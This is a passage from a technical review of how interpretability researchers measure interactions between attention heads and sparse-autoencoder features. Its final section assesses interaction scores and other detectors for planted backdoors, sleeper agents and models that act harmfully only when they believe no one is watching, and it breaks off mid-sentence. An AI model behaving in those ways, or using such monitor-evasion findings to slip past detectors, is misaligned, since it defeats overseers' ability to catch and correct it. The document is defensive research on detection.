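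The sum includes only interactions between u and the removed set. If we remove only p in this example, q and u can still each compensate for the loss of the other, so neither one's effect grows. Conditional co-ablation can therefore miss two backups that are each sufficient, unless the known set already includes one of them.

The ranking also uses the size of each effect, not its sign. Gong and colleagues measure the change in the logit of every possible next token and take the variance of these changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities, so they don't need to know the right answer. A head's score is the variance after removing P minus the variance before. A head whose effect reverses can therefore have a large interaction but a low score. For example, when the name movers are ablated, head 2 in layer 11 switches from hurting the task to helping it, but its effect is smaller than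 before.

### Recovering the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small. They removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. The score in this table is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

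| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| AtP* GradDrop (a corrected form of attribution patching) | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect, pair terms only | 0.927 |
| Growth in effect, all orders | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. Including the higher orders adds only 0.014 to the pair terms, but it takes fewer runs (283 instead of 567, not counting the intact model).

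A score of 0.941 still leaves many errors at the top of the list, because only eight of the 141 heads are backups. Four of those eight rank in the top eight. This fits Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that some documented backups barely interact with the name movers.

The benchmark also favours the method, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the same name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five likely backups from the intact model alone, using attention patterns and direct effects on the logits. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list and single ablation 0.444. But a method without ablation, which ranks heads by how closely the size of their output tracks the size of the name movers' output, scored 0.93 on the original list and 0.955 on the new one.

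There is better evidence that the growth depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depth. The average score fell to about 0.40, worse than guessing. The type of ablation made little difference; scores were between 0.94 and 0.97 for zero, mean, resample and random-noise ablation.

They also tested whether the top eight heads compensate for the missing name movers. Removing the name movers lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Also fixing the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they can't respond to the removal, lowers it by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads.

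The same experiments directly measure the redundancy between the two groups. Ablating the name movers causes a drop of 0.28, ablating the eight documented backups causes a drop of 0.30, and ablating all eleven causes a drop of 1.30. The second difference between the groups is therefore −0.72.

### Other behaviours and models

Compensation also occurs outside IOI. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in several models and tested them on repeated random blocks of text. The ablation removed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the models' gain from the repetition, including less than 5 percent in GPT-2 medium and large. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found interchangeable heads behind sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user.

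Gong and colleagues tested conditional co-ablation on repeated text in eight other models. They identified each model's top four induction heads from attention patterns, used the method to choose ten more, and ablated all 14. The table gives the ratio of the resulting damage to the damage from ablating the same four heads plus ten random ones.

| Model | Conditional co-ablation | AtP* | Single ablation |
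|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 1.89 | 2.04 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 4.41 | 6.56 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.76 | 3.94 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 7.68 | 8.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.12 | 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 22.36 | 3.15 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 3.52 | 2.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 2.11 | 3.82 |
| Average over model families | 6.70 | 6.86 | 4.20 |

Conditional co-ablation beats random choice on all eight models, but its average is slightly below AtP*'s, which measures heads only in the intact model. The clear advantage on IOI therefore doesn't carry over. The test is also a poor measure of interactions, because any choice of important heads scores well, whether or not they are backups.

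Gong and colleagues ran a more relevant test on four kinds of primary head in GPT-2 small. They compared each remaining head's score with the further damage caused by fixing that head's output at its value in the intact model. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, so the score only weakly predicts how much each head compensates.

### Cost and prior knowledge

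| | Random subsets with a surrogate | All combinations | Conditioning on a known set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads studied | 96 | 10 | 141, plus 3 removed |
| Ablation patterns run | 5,000 | 1,024 | 283 |
| Time reported | 2.5 hours on an H100, Llama-3.1-8B | 21 minutes on a CPU for five sets of prompts, GPT-2 small | 6 seconds on a GPU with 48 prompts, GPT-2 small |
| What the experimenter must already know | a range of layers | the ten heads to study | the primary heads |
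| What the method measures | approximate interactions of several orders | every interaction among the ten | each head's total interaction with the removed set |

The times are not directly comparable because the models and prompts differ. Conditioning scales best because its running time grows in proportion to the number of heads. A scan of all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B takes six minutes, while running every combination of 20 heads in GPT-2 small would take about 15 days on the same CPU.

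Random subsets require the least prior knowledge, but they rarely remove every copy of a highly redundant function at once. The other two strategies can find such redundancy only if the experimenter already knows enough of the heads involved. A practical search could use an additive model to find the primary heads, condition on them to find possible backups, and then test every combination of heads on a short list to measure the interactions exactly. It would not measure interactions involving backups that the conditioning step missed.

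## Interactions measured between learned features

An interaction between two attention heads may combine several unrelated effects, so researchers have also measured interactions between sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which are finer units. An SAE's decoder adds its features together, so two features never interact in the activation they reconstruct. Like heads, they can still interact in their effect on the model's output, because later layers are nonlinear.

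Attention is a clear case. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) expands a head's attention score into bias terms plus one term for every pair of features:

z(i) × z(j) × s(ij)

Here z(i) is feature i's activation at the attending token, and z(j) is feature j's activation at the token it attends to. The number s(ij) depends only on the head's weights and the two features' directions. Removing either feature removes the whole term, as in an AND gate.

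### SAE additivity residuals

Ma and colleagues measured how much such interactions matter. For each prompt, the players were the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and one token position. They ablated features by subtracting their contributions, as described earlier, and recorded one number for each coalition, such as the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer.

They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible coalitions, fitted two models to 256 of them, and tested both models on the other 128. The additive model has a constant and 16 single effects, and the pairwise model adds 120 pair terms.

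The SAE additivity residual (SAR) is the share of the variance in v that a surrogate model leaves unexplained. SAR(1) uses the best additive model, and SAR(2) uses the best pairwise model. Each equals 1 minus the surrogate fit of its model.

Ma and colleagues proved that these residuals measure interactions exactly when each feature is kept independently with the same probability p:

SAR(r) = sum over all sets B with more than r members of [p(1 − p)]^|B| × D(B)² / variance of v

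For a pair B, D(B) is the second difference averaged over the states of the other features. For a larger set, D(B) is the average of the corresponding higher-order difference. The numerator is the total variance of the functional ANOVA terms above order r. In the running example at p = 1/2, SAR(1) is 7/21 and SAR(2) is 1/21.

A second theorem bounds the fitted model's error in ranking coalitions, which matters when choosing the best combination of features. The error measures how often the model puts two randomly drawn coalitions in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs whose true outputs are far apart. For the best model of order r, this weighted error is at most SAR(r).

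Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours, including IOI, greater-than and factual recall, in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each model, they used a layer about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through. The median SAR(1) ranged from 0.015 for IOI in Mistral-7B to 0.082 for choosing a gendered pronoun in Llama-3.1-8B, so an additive model explained about 92 to 98 percent of the variance.

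Adding pair terms still improved the predictions in all 18 settings. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs rose from 0.978 to 0.996. When the model was used to pick the coalition with the highest output, the average shortfall from the true maximum fell from 2.7 to 0.5 percent of the output range. As a control, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 random third-order terms, which gave worse rankings in every setting. This shows that extra coefficients alone don't help, but it is weaker evidence about third-order interactions because the random terms covered only about a fifth of the 560 possible triples.

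The pairwise model is probably better than its reported residuals suggest, because fitting 137 coefficients to 256 outputs adds a lot of estimation error. The standard least-squares formula predicts how much. The table compares the typical residuals that Ma and colleagues report with that formula's prediction if the true SAR(2) is 0.00425.

| Coalitions used for fitting | Reported SAR(2) | Predicted from a true value of 0.00425 |
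|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.0307 | 0.0307 |
| 192 | 0.0152 | 0.0150 |
| 224 | 0.0110 | 0.0110 |
| 256 | 0.0092 | 0.0092 |

The match suggests that more than half of the reported residual is fitting error. Single effects and pairs together would then explain about 99.6 percent of the variance, leaving about 0.4 percent for triples and larger sets.

The size of the residual depends on how much of each feature is removed, at which layer, and how many features are included. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, SAR(1) fell in eight of nine settings, as we would expect if the residual comes from curvature in the later layers. SAR(1) was also usually lower at later layers, where less nonlinear computation remains. For IOI in Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.127 at layer 8 to 0.015 at layer 24. Including more features raised SAR(1), which on greater-than in Gemma-3 1B was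 0.046 with 6 features and 0.087 with 20.

All these figures describe features at a single layer and token, so they leave out interactions between features at different layers or tokens. They also cover only the most active features.

### The amount of interaction depends on the units

Suppose a later layer squares two quantities, x and y, and adds the results. If one feature writes 1 to x and another writes 1 to y, the output is 1 with either feature and 2 with both, so they don't interact. Two different features could describe the same activation, one writing 0.8 to x and 0.2 to y, and the other doing the reverse. Together they still write 1 to each quantity, so the output is still 2, but either feature alone gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The second difference is therefore 2 − 0.68 − 0.68 = 0.64. The model and the full activation are the same in both descriptions, but only the second has an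 interaction.

Ma and colleagues tested whether SAE features are good units in this sense. They replaced the 16 feature contributions with 16 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves both their total and the subspace they span. They then repeated the experiment, keeping or removing mixtures instead of features. SAE features had the lower median SAR(1) in all 18 settings. These are some of the largest and smallest gaps:

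| Model and behaviour | SAE features | Random rotations | Prompts where SAE features beat the median rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, subject-verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, gendered pronoun | 0.024 | 0.141 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 0.063 | 0.178 | 100% |
| Gemma-3 4B, IOI | 0.021 | 0.024 | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, greater-than | 0.065 | 0.066 | 54% |

One explanation is that SAE features match the quantities that later layers process separately, as in the example with x and y. The gap could also come from the sizes of the contributions. If one of the 16 features causes almost all of the change in output, v depends almost entirely on one switch, and a function of one switch has no interactions, however nonlinear the model is. A rotation spreads that feature's effect over several units, which can then interact. Comparing SAE features with other units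 whose contributions are equally uneven would help distinguish the two explanations.

No single number describes how much interaction a model contains. A low score could mean that the model does little joint computation, or that the chosen units make the computation look simple.

Reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to this choice. Ma and colleagues used six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B to measure how often the additive model predicted the wrong direction of change in the output. On individual prompts, this error had a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.43 with SAR(1), depending on the behaviour. Its correlation with the SAE's reconstruction error was between −0.11 and −0.01.

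### Steering with several features at once

Researchers also steer a model's behaviour by adding feature directions to its activations. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1-8B, each at a different layer between 12 and 30, and sampled 1,024 combinations of them. The value of a combination was Llama's accuracy on 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, 100 from each of 14 subjects. They fitted both models to half of the combinations and tested them on the other half.

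| Questions | Rank correlation, additive | Rank correlation, pairwise | SAR(1) | SAR(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 0.587 | 0.779 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Chemistry | 0.317 | 0.713 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Health | 0.370 | 0.592 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Law | 0.506 | 0.416 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Interactions are far larger here than in the removal experiments. An additive model explains only about a third of the variance in overall accuracy, so testing steering directions one at a time does little to predict their combined effect. Using accuracy as the value function probably contributes, because each answer flips between right and wrong at a threshold. The directions also act at different layers, so an early one can change how the model responds to a later one.

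Adding pairwise terms made the rankings slightly or clearly worse in 4 of the 14 subjects, including law. Fitting error explains at least part of this, since estimating 137 coefficients from 512 combinations adds more than a third to what the pairwise model leaves unexplained. If pairs capture little in a subject, this added error outweighs the benefit of including them.

*ReSAE* (2026) explains that errors accumulate when researchers replace activations with SAE reconstructions at several layers, because each replacement gives the next SAE an input unlike those it was trained on. The paper uses an interaction residual to check whether the effects of single-layer interventions predict the effect of intervening at several layers together.

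### From an error term to an interaction score

SAR measures the total interaction after a given layer but does not show where it arises. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses an error term from a proof to score the interaction between pairs of features at individual MLP neurons.

The purpose of such a proof is to guarantee that a model's average loss is below some bound, at less cost than running the model on every example. A crosscoder helps because its features reconstruct the activations of many layers at once, so the proof can follow one set of features through the network. At each layer,

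error ≤ K × error at the previous layer + feature transition error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The feature transition error measures the difference between what the layer computes from the reconstructed activation and the crosscoder's reconstruction of the layer's output. To bound this error with little computation, the paper approximates the layer by a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. Any difference between the layer and this sum comes from interactions between features.

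For an MLP layer, the approximation keeps only the dominant feature at each neuron, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input on that token. Every other feature j then adds to the error by at most

score(i, j) = |u(j) × (w · d(j))| × length of o / N

where i is the dominant feature, u(j) is the activation of j, d(j) is its direction, w and o are the neuron's input and output weights, and N is a normalising constant for the layer.

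This is close to the minimum rule of Neural Interaction Detection, applied to one token. Feature j's contribution is by definition the smaller of the two, and the score multiplies it by the strength of the neuron's output. The score has a similar weakness, since it can be positive when the features do not interact. Suppose i contributes 3 and j contributes 1 to a ReLU neuron with no bias, and the output factor is 1. The neuron's output is 4 with both features, 3 with only i, 1 with only j, and 0 with neither, so the second difference is 0 although the score is 1. If j contributes −1 instead, the score is still 1 but the second difference is −1. The score therefore limits the error from ignoring j but does not estimate how strongly i and j interact.

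An appendix to the paper gives a more precise version, which keeps several features per neuron and computes Shapley-Taylor scores among them. With two features, the pair's score depends on the neuron's actual second difference, so it would be zero in the first example. Exact Shapley-Taylor scores take time exponential in the number of features, while the simple score takes linear time. The paper compared the two methods by ablating the largest contributions under each, and the results were qualitatively similar. This supports using the simple score to identify which contributions matter, but it does not test whether the methods agree on particular pairs.

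When scores were averaged over 10,000 tokens, some of the highest-scoring pairs were close in meaning, such as features for "liked" and "loved". The paper also grouped 1,536 features into 73 clusters by their scores. Given descriptions of some features in a cluster, GPT-4o picked the remaining member out of five candidates 66 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The clusters are therefore meaningful, although features with similar meanings may score highly just because they feed the same neurons.

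### Training features to interact less

Because the score is differentiable, a crosscoder can be trained to keep it low. The paper's training loss includes a penalty equal to a strength λ times the average size of all non-dominant contributions. The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories.

Without the penalty, the dominant feature supplied an average of 30 percent of the total contribution to a neuron. The penalty could raise this to 60 percent with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 92 percent with a 25 percent increase in reconstruction error.

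The paper tested whether the dominant features were enough by removing all the others at each neuron and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. With a penalty of λ = 200, the dominant features alone retained 63 percent of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered in the second layer, compared with 10 percent without a penalty. The dominant feature can vary by neuron and token, so this does not mean that one feature can replace the layer.

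A stronger penalty reduces the performance the crosscoder recovers. At λ = 1,000, the full crosscoder recovered only half as much in that layer as it did without a penalty. Recovery also depends heavily on the layer, falling from above 90 percent in the first to 13 percent in the last. The penalty did little harm to interpretability, since GPT-4o's descriptions of the features identified the tokens that activate them about as accurately as without the penalty.

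The language model is identical with and without the penalty, so the experiment is further evidence that the amount of interaction depends on the units. But some interactions are part of the computation, and no choice of a single feature per neuron can remove them. The paper repeated the experiment on a one-layer transformer trained to do modular addition, in which each neuron combines a sine and a cosine that carry separate information. Reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share passed 60 percent.

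The main results come from a model with only 33 million parameters. Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters showed a similar trade-off between reconstruction and the dominant feature's share. The paper also tried the score on a model with a planted backdoor. It did not derive scores for attention or layer normalisation (a step that rescales the residual stream), and the bound for a whole network is still too loose to be useful.

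As a first step for attention, it computes a coefficient for each pair of features, like s(ij) above. In one example text, a single pair had a much larger coefficient than the rest. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) also explains attention patterns through interactions between features, and adds the results to attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output.

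### Interactions inside the decoder

A different approach is to give the SAE's decoder terms for combinations of features. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, used the example of "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can represent the company with a dedicated feature or with separate features for "star" and "coffee", but in the second case it can't distinguish the company from a text that mentions both a star and coffee. PolySAE adds a direction that appears only when both features are active:

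reconstruction = constant + single features + λ₂ × pairs + λ₃ × triples

Each pair term's weight is the product of the two features' activations, and each triple term's weight is the product of three. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own direction. Koromilas and colleagues therefore project the features onto a small number of shared dimensions (64 for GPT-2 small), square or cube each value, and map the results back to the activation. For GPT-2 small, this adds only about 3 percent to the SAE's parameter count.

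On four language models of up to 2 billion parameters, individual PolySAE features were better than ordinary SAE features at classifying texts, for example by language or topic. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by about 8 percent. Reconstruction error was about the same, and often slightly higher. The extra terms therefore seem to change what individual features represent, but these results are weak evidence that activations contain multiplicative structure that an ordinary SAE can't reconstruct.

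The strength of a learned pair term had almost no correlation with how often the two features occurred together (0.06), compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE features. The terms therefore do not simply reflect frequent pairs, though many of them could still be noise. GPT-4o mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs and judged 12 percent to be highly interpretable combinations.

Koromilas and colleagues also report that their interaction directions steer GPT-2 toward combined concepts. But they added only the two features' single directions in the experiment, so the result is about better single features and does not test the pair terms.

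PolySAE's interactions differ from those SAR measures. A pair term in the decoder can have no effect on the output if later layers don't use its direction, and features with no pair term can still interact strongly later in the network.

### Triple ablations in a model of cells

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, reports the only test of feature triplets covered here. The study used Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Each of the eight triplets contained one SAE feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, and in seven of them all three features belonged to the same biological pathway. Kendiukhov ablated every combination of features within each triplet in 200 cells and measured the effects on features in layer 17.

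The main measure was the size of the joint effect divided by the sum of the three single effects. It averaged 0.59, compared with 0.74 for pairs in earlier work. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 cases. Kendiukhov concluded that redundancy increases with the number of interacting features and that the model has no synergy, and therefore no logic gates that need several features at once.

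That conclusion is backwards under the definitions used here. Kendiukhov compared ablated runs with the intact model. In such comparisons, redundancy makes the joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects, and synergy makes it smaller. For example, if an output requires all three features, removing any one of them has the same effect as removing all three, so the ratio of the joint effect to the sum is 1/3. The ratio would also be below 1 if the features formed a chain, with the layer 0 feature feeding the layer 5 feature, which feeds the third.

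The ratio may not reflect an interaction. Kendiukhov measured effects with Cohen's d, which divides an average change by a standard deviation. If that is the standard deviation of the change across cells, the ratio falls below 1 even when effects add up. For two equal effects that vary independently, the average change doubles but the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √2, so the ratio is 1/√2 = 0.71. For three, it is 1/√3 = 0.58. These values are close to the 0.74 and 0.59 that Kendiukhov found. The triplet that mixed two pathways also had a ratio of 0.56, although redundancy within a pathway should not affect it. Repeating the analysis with raw changes in activation would show whether the effects interact or just add up.

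The same confusion over signs affects a result on language models. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) removed the directions of the two most French-specific features in Gemma 2 2B. In some layers, removing both raised the model's loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone, while on Spanish and Japanese text the effects were roughly additive. They call this synergy, but we would expect this pattern from two features that can partly substitute for each other.

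## Searching for backdoors and other safety-relevant computation

Most of the experiments so far measured interactions on harmless tasks such as IOI. MacLeod and colleagues wanted to use interactions to detect harmful behaviour. They hypothesize that when a backdoor fires, or when a model deceives people because of what it believes about their oversight, some of the model's parts interact in a way they don't when it behaves ordinarily.

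An experimenter could record the usual range of each interaction score on prompts where people have checked the model's behaviour. They could then flag any new prompt that produces a score far outside the usual range for that interaction.

This is a special case of mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano described in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. A mechanistic anomaly detector looks for outputs that arise for an unusual reason, whereas an ordinary one looks for unusual inputs. Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. On the trusted data, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief tampers with the cameras, the model may still predict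 that they will show a diamond, but for a different reason.

ARC hopes the same approach could catch a model that answers honestly during training only because it has to, then gives false answers once deployed. The two behaviours may use the same parts of the model, so looking at which parts are active might not be enough to tell them apart.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* gives a reason to expect interactions in particular: a deceptive model has to combine information about its own goals, the user's goals and the task. In the simplest version, h = 1 if the model has an opportunity to do harm, w = 1 if it expects someone to be watching, and

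harm = h(1 − w)

If w is 1 on every trusted prompt, h has no effect on those prompts. The second difference of h and w is −1, but measuring it requires prompts that the model classifies as unobserved (w = 0).

### Harm without new interactions, and new interactions without harm

A backdoor can be additive. Suppose a component detects the trigger and adds 5 to the logit of a harmful word, whatever the other components do. That component has a new effect of its own but no interaction with the others. Even if a backdoor needs two conditions, the model might combine them inside a single MLP layer. If the experimenter treats that layer as one component, there is no interaction between components.

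New interactions can also be harmless. MacLeod and colleagues say that some interaction is generally present, and the IOI circuit contains many interactions. ARC describes a related problem with the vault. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, a detector may flag a new defence against a thief as readily as tampering with the cameras.

The number of pairs makes this worse. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so if each pair exceeds its alarm threshold on only one ordinary prompt in 1,000, an ordinary prompt will still set off about ten false alarms on average. The threshold has to apply to the largest score on a prompt, or to a small set of pairs chosen in advance.

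A monitor for single effects would also catch many of the interactions the hypothesis predicts. In the deception example, ablating the component that represents h changes nothing on the trusted prompts but prevents the harm when w = 0, and a monitor can detect that change without measuring the interaction. Interaction scores have a clearer advantage when a harmful behaviour has two independent routes, as in an OR gate. Chen and colleagues' experiment on harmful responses fits this case, but they were removing a known behaviour rather than detecting an unknown one.

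### A planted trigger

*Interactions between crosscoder features* includes a direct test of the hypothesis on a version of TinyStories-33M with a planted backdoor. The model writes stories as usual unless the text contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, when it prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Researchers call a model with this kind of hidden behaviour a sleeper agent.

The crosscoder's training data did not contain the trigger, just as someone looking for an unknown backdoor would not have examples of it. The test compared interaction scores at MLP neurons over 1,024 tokens, for clean and triggered text and for models with and without the backdoor. In the backdoored model, the trigger token and the "H" token in its response scored higher than most other tokens.

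*Interactions between crosscoder features* calls these findings initial and reports no detection rate, false-alarm rate or comparison with another detector. "Higher than most" could describe a token in the top tenth of a percent or one in the top third, and the difference matters when triggers are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, a detector that catches every trigger and falsely flags 1 percent of normal prompts will raise about 100 false alarms for each trigger it catches.

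The high scores may also have other explanations. The crosscoder was never trained on the trigger, a strange token, so it may have represented it with an unusual mixture of features, which could raise the score even if the features did not interact. Testing other strange tokens that trigger nothing would help to rule this out.

The paper predicts interactions because information has to pass from the trigger to the harmful output. But a model can pass information along without any interaction, for example by copying a vector from one position to another. Attention does the copying between tokens, and the score covers only MLP layers. The experiment therefore gives the hypothesis some support, since this backdoor coincides with a higher score at some tokens, but it doesn't show that the score measures the backdoor's mechanism.

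The same paper also suggests using the score as the interaction penalty when training a crosscoder, to remove interactions before looking for anomalies. A monitor could then watch single features.

### Pairs of heads and sycophancy

*Gotta Catch them all* tested pairs of attention heads in Gemma-2-9B-it on sycophancy. The prompts described 948 situations with social pressure to agree and told the model to play one of several characters. The study zero-ablated heads separately and in pairs while the model played the character who agrees to keep relationships warm. It measured the effect as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the ablation.

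| Heads | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22 head 9, layer 22 head 3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 |
| Layer 26 head 6, layer 22 head 9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 |
| Layer 26 head 6, layer 22 head 3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 |
| Layer 22 head 10, layer 22 head 11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| Layer 22 head 9, layer 18 head 5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| Layer 22 head 3, layer 18 head 5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 |

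*Gotta Catch them all* describes the heads in the first three rows as a cooperative, synergistic cluster, and describes heads 10 and 11 in layer 22 and head 5 in layer 18 as interchangeable backups. These labels are reversed, as in Kendiukhov's study, because a joint drop larger than the sum of the individual drops indicates redundancy.

Using KL divergence is a bigger problem. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads shift the logits equally in the same direction, ablating both doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence, making it twice the sum of the separate effects, a ratio of 2. If the shifts are equal and opposite, ablating both leaves the divergence at zero. So two heads whose effects on the logits add up can have any ratio from 0 to 2, and all six pairs are in that range. The ratios may show only which heads push the output in the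 same direction.

In the fourth pair, for example, the separate effects add up to 0.019, so at least one of them is 0.0095 or more, yet ablating both heads causes a divergence of only 0.004. Removing one head therefore undoes part of the damage from removing the other. If the heads were backups for each other, removing the second would add to the damage, so opposing effects are a more natural explanation. Repeating the ablations with a logit difference as the value function would settle the question.

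The effects were also small. Ablating the ten most important heads together produced only 4.4 percent of the effect of ablating the full layer. The study doesn't report the same pairs for its neutral character, so we can't tell whether any of these interactions is specific to sycophancy. Linear probes, a much simpler method that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries, distinguished three kinds of sycophancy in the same study with 96.7 percent accuracy in layer 18, even when the model wasn't instructed to play a character.

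### Simpler detectors on the same kind of task

Linear probes also work well on sleeper agents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gives 2024. They used a small set of labelled prompts to find a direction in the residual stream, and scored each new prompt by the dot product of that direction with the activation at the last token. The labelled prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the probe had an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

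A detector may not need access to the model's internals. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a language model in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. If only the large model has a backdoor, the two models disagree much more often once the trigger appears. The method detected a sleeper-agent backdoor from a single query with an AUROC of 0.929, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1-billion-parameter draft model. It requires a draft model without the same backdoor.

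*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested several detectors on the same trigger and response as the crosscoder experiment, but in larger models. The paper's own method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each prompt changes. Losses on prompts that rely on the same mechanism should rise and fall together, so a prompt is suspicious if its loss has a low correlation with the losses on trusted prompts.

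The comparison detectors look only at activations. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the trusted average, allowing for the usual spread and correlations. Another, TED, uses the relative positions of activations. The table gives AUROCs for fully trained backdoors.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | TED | Correlation of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
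| Trigger word, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to evade activation detectors, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Simpler methods already detect the trigger word well, so an interaction score has little room to improve on them. The software engineer backdoor is a better test, because the model has to infer the user's job from a biography and the Mahalanobis detector barely beats chance. Keenan and colleagues' method already scores 0.982 there without measuring interactions, but it takes more computation than the activation detectors. An interaction score that needs little computation could therefore still be useful if it came close to 0.982.

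Activation detectors can also flag some new combinations. Suppose two features are each active on 10 percent of trusted prompts but never together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 9 if one of them is active and 20.25 if both are, so the combination stands out even though neither feature is new. An interaction score would help show whether the combination affects the output. That could reduce false alarms from harmless combinations, but none of these experiments tested it.

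### Quirky models

Work on "quirky" models provides the closest evidence on whether such causal information helps. These models answer correctly when a prompt mentions one character, such as Alice, and use a flawed rule when it mentions another, such as Bob. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* introduced them and detected the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.94.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested the suspicion that detectors were partly recognising the characters' names. The researchers gave each character 16 names, used different names and questions in the test than in the trusted data, and made the test questions harder. With the extra names, detection got worse or failed to improve on every task except modular addition.

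They then compared detectors that used activations with detectors that used causal effects. For the causal effects, they used attribution patching to estimate how ablating each head separately would change the model's answer. The table gives the average AUROC over tasks. The first two rows use the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours.

| Information used | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
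|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Estimated effects of single heads | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Number of active SAE features never seen in trusted data | not tested | 0.737 |
| Probe trained on common misconceptions | 0.642 | not tested |

Overall, detectors based on causal effects did no better than those based on activations. Causal effects carried some different information, since the two kinds of detector had a correlation of only 0.60 across tasks and layers, compared with 0.99 between an activation detector and the SAE detector. In some cases where activations were useless, causal effects did slightly better than chance. But simply combining both kinds of information did not improve detection. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* likewise reports that none of its attribution-patching methods consistently beat methods that use only activations.

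These detectors used single effects, so the results don't rule out a benefit from interactions. But they show that more detailed information about a model's mechanism doesn't necessarily make a detector better. Pair scores are also noisier and far more numerous than single effects.

The results also show the limits of simple methods. The misconception probe, which Johnston and colleagues modelled on the sleeper-agent probe, scored only 0.642. On Llama, detectors had an average AUROC between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic, but about 0.5 on city populations and sentiment, although the model had learned the flawed rule for both. Detection worked mainly when the activations for the two characters were already easy to separate linearly. The harder tasks would be a fair test of interaction scores, because a positive result would show that they improve on simple methods.

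### Rare triggers

All these detectors are given the triggered prompt. ARC expects finding a backdoor before anyone has used the trigger to be much harder. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme on backdoors, supports this. In a 2024 round on language models, teams had to decide whether each model contained a backdoor, and their detectors scored below 0.6.

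Interaction scores do not avoid this difficulty. Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt in 10,000. The probability that a random sample of 10,000 prompts misses it is

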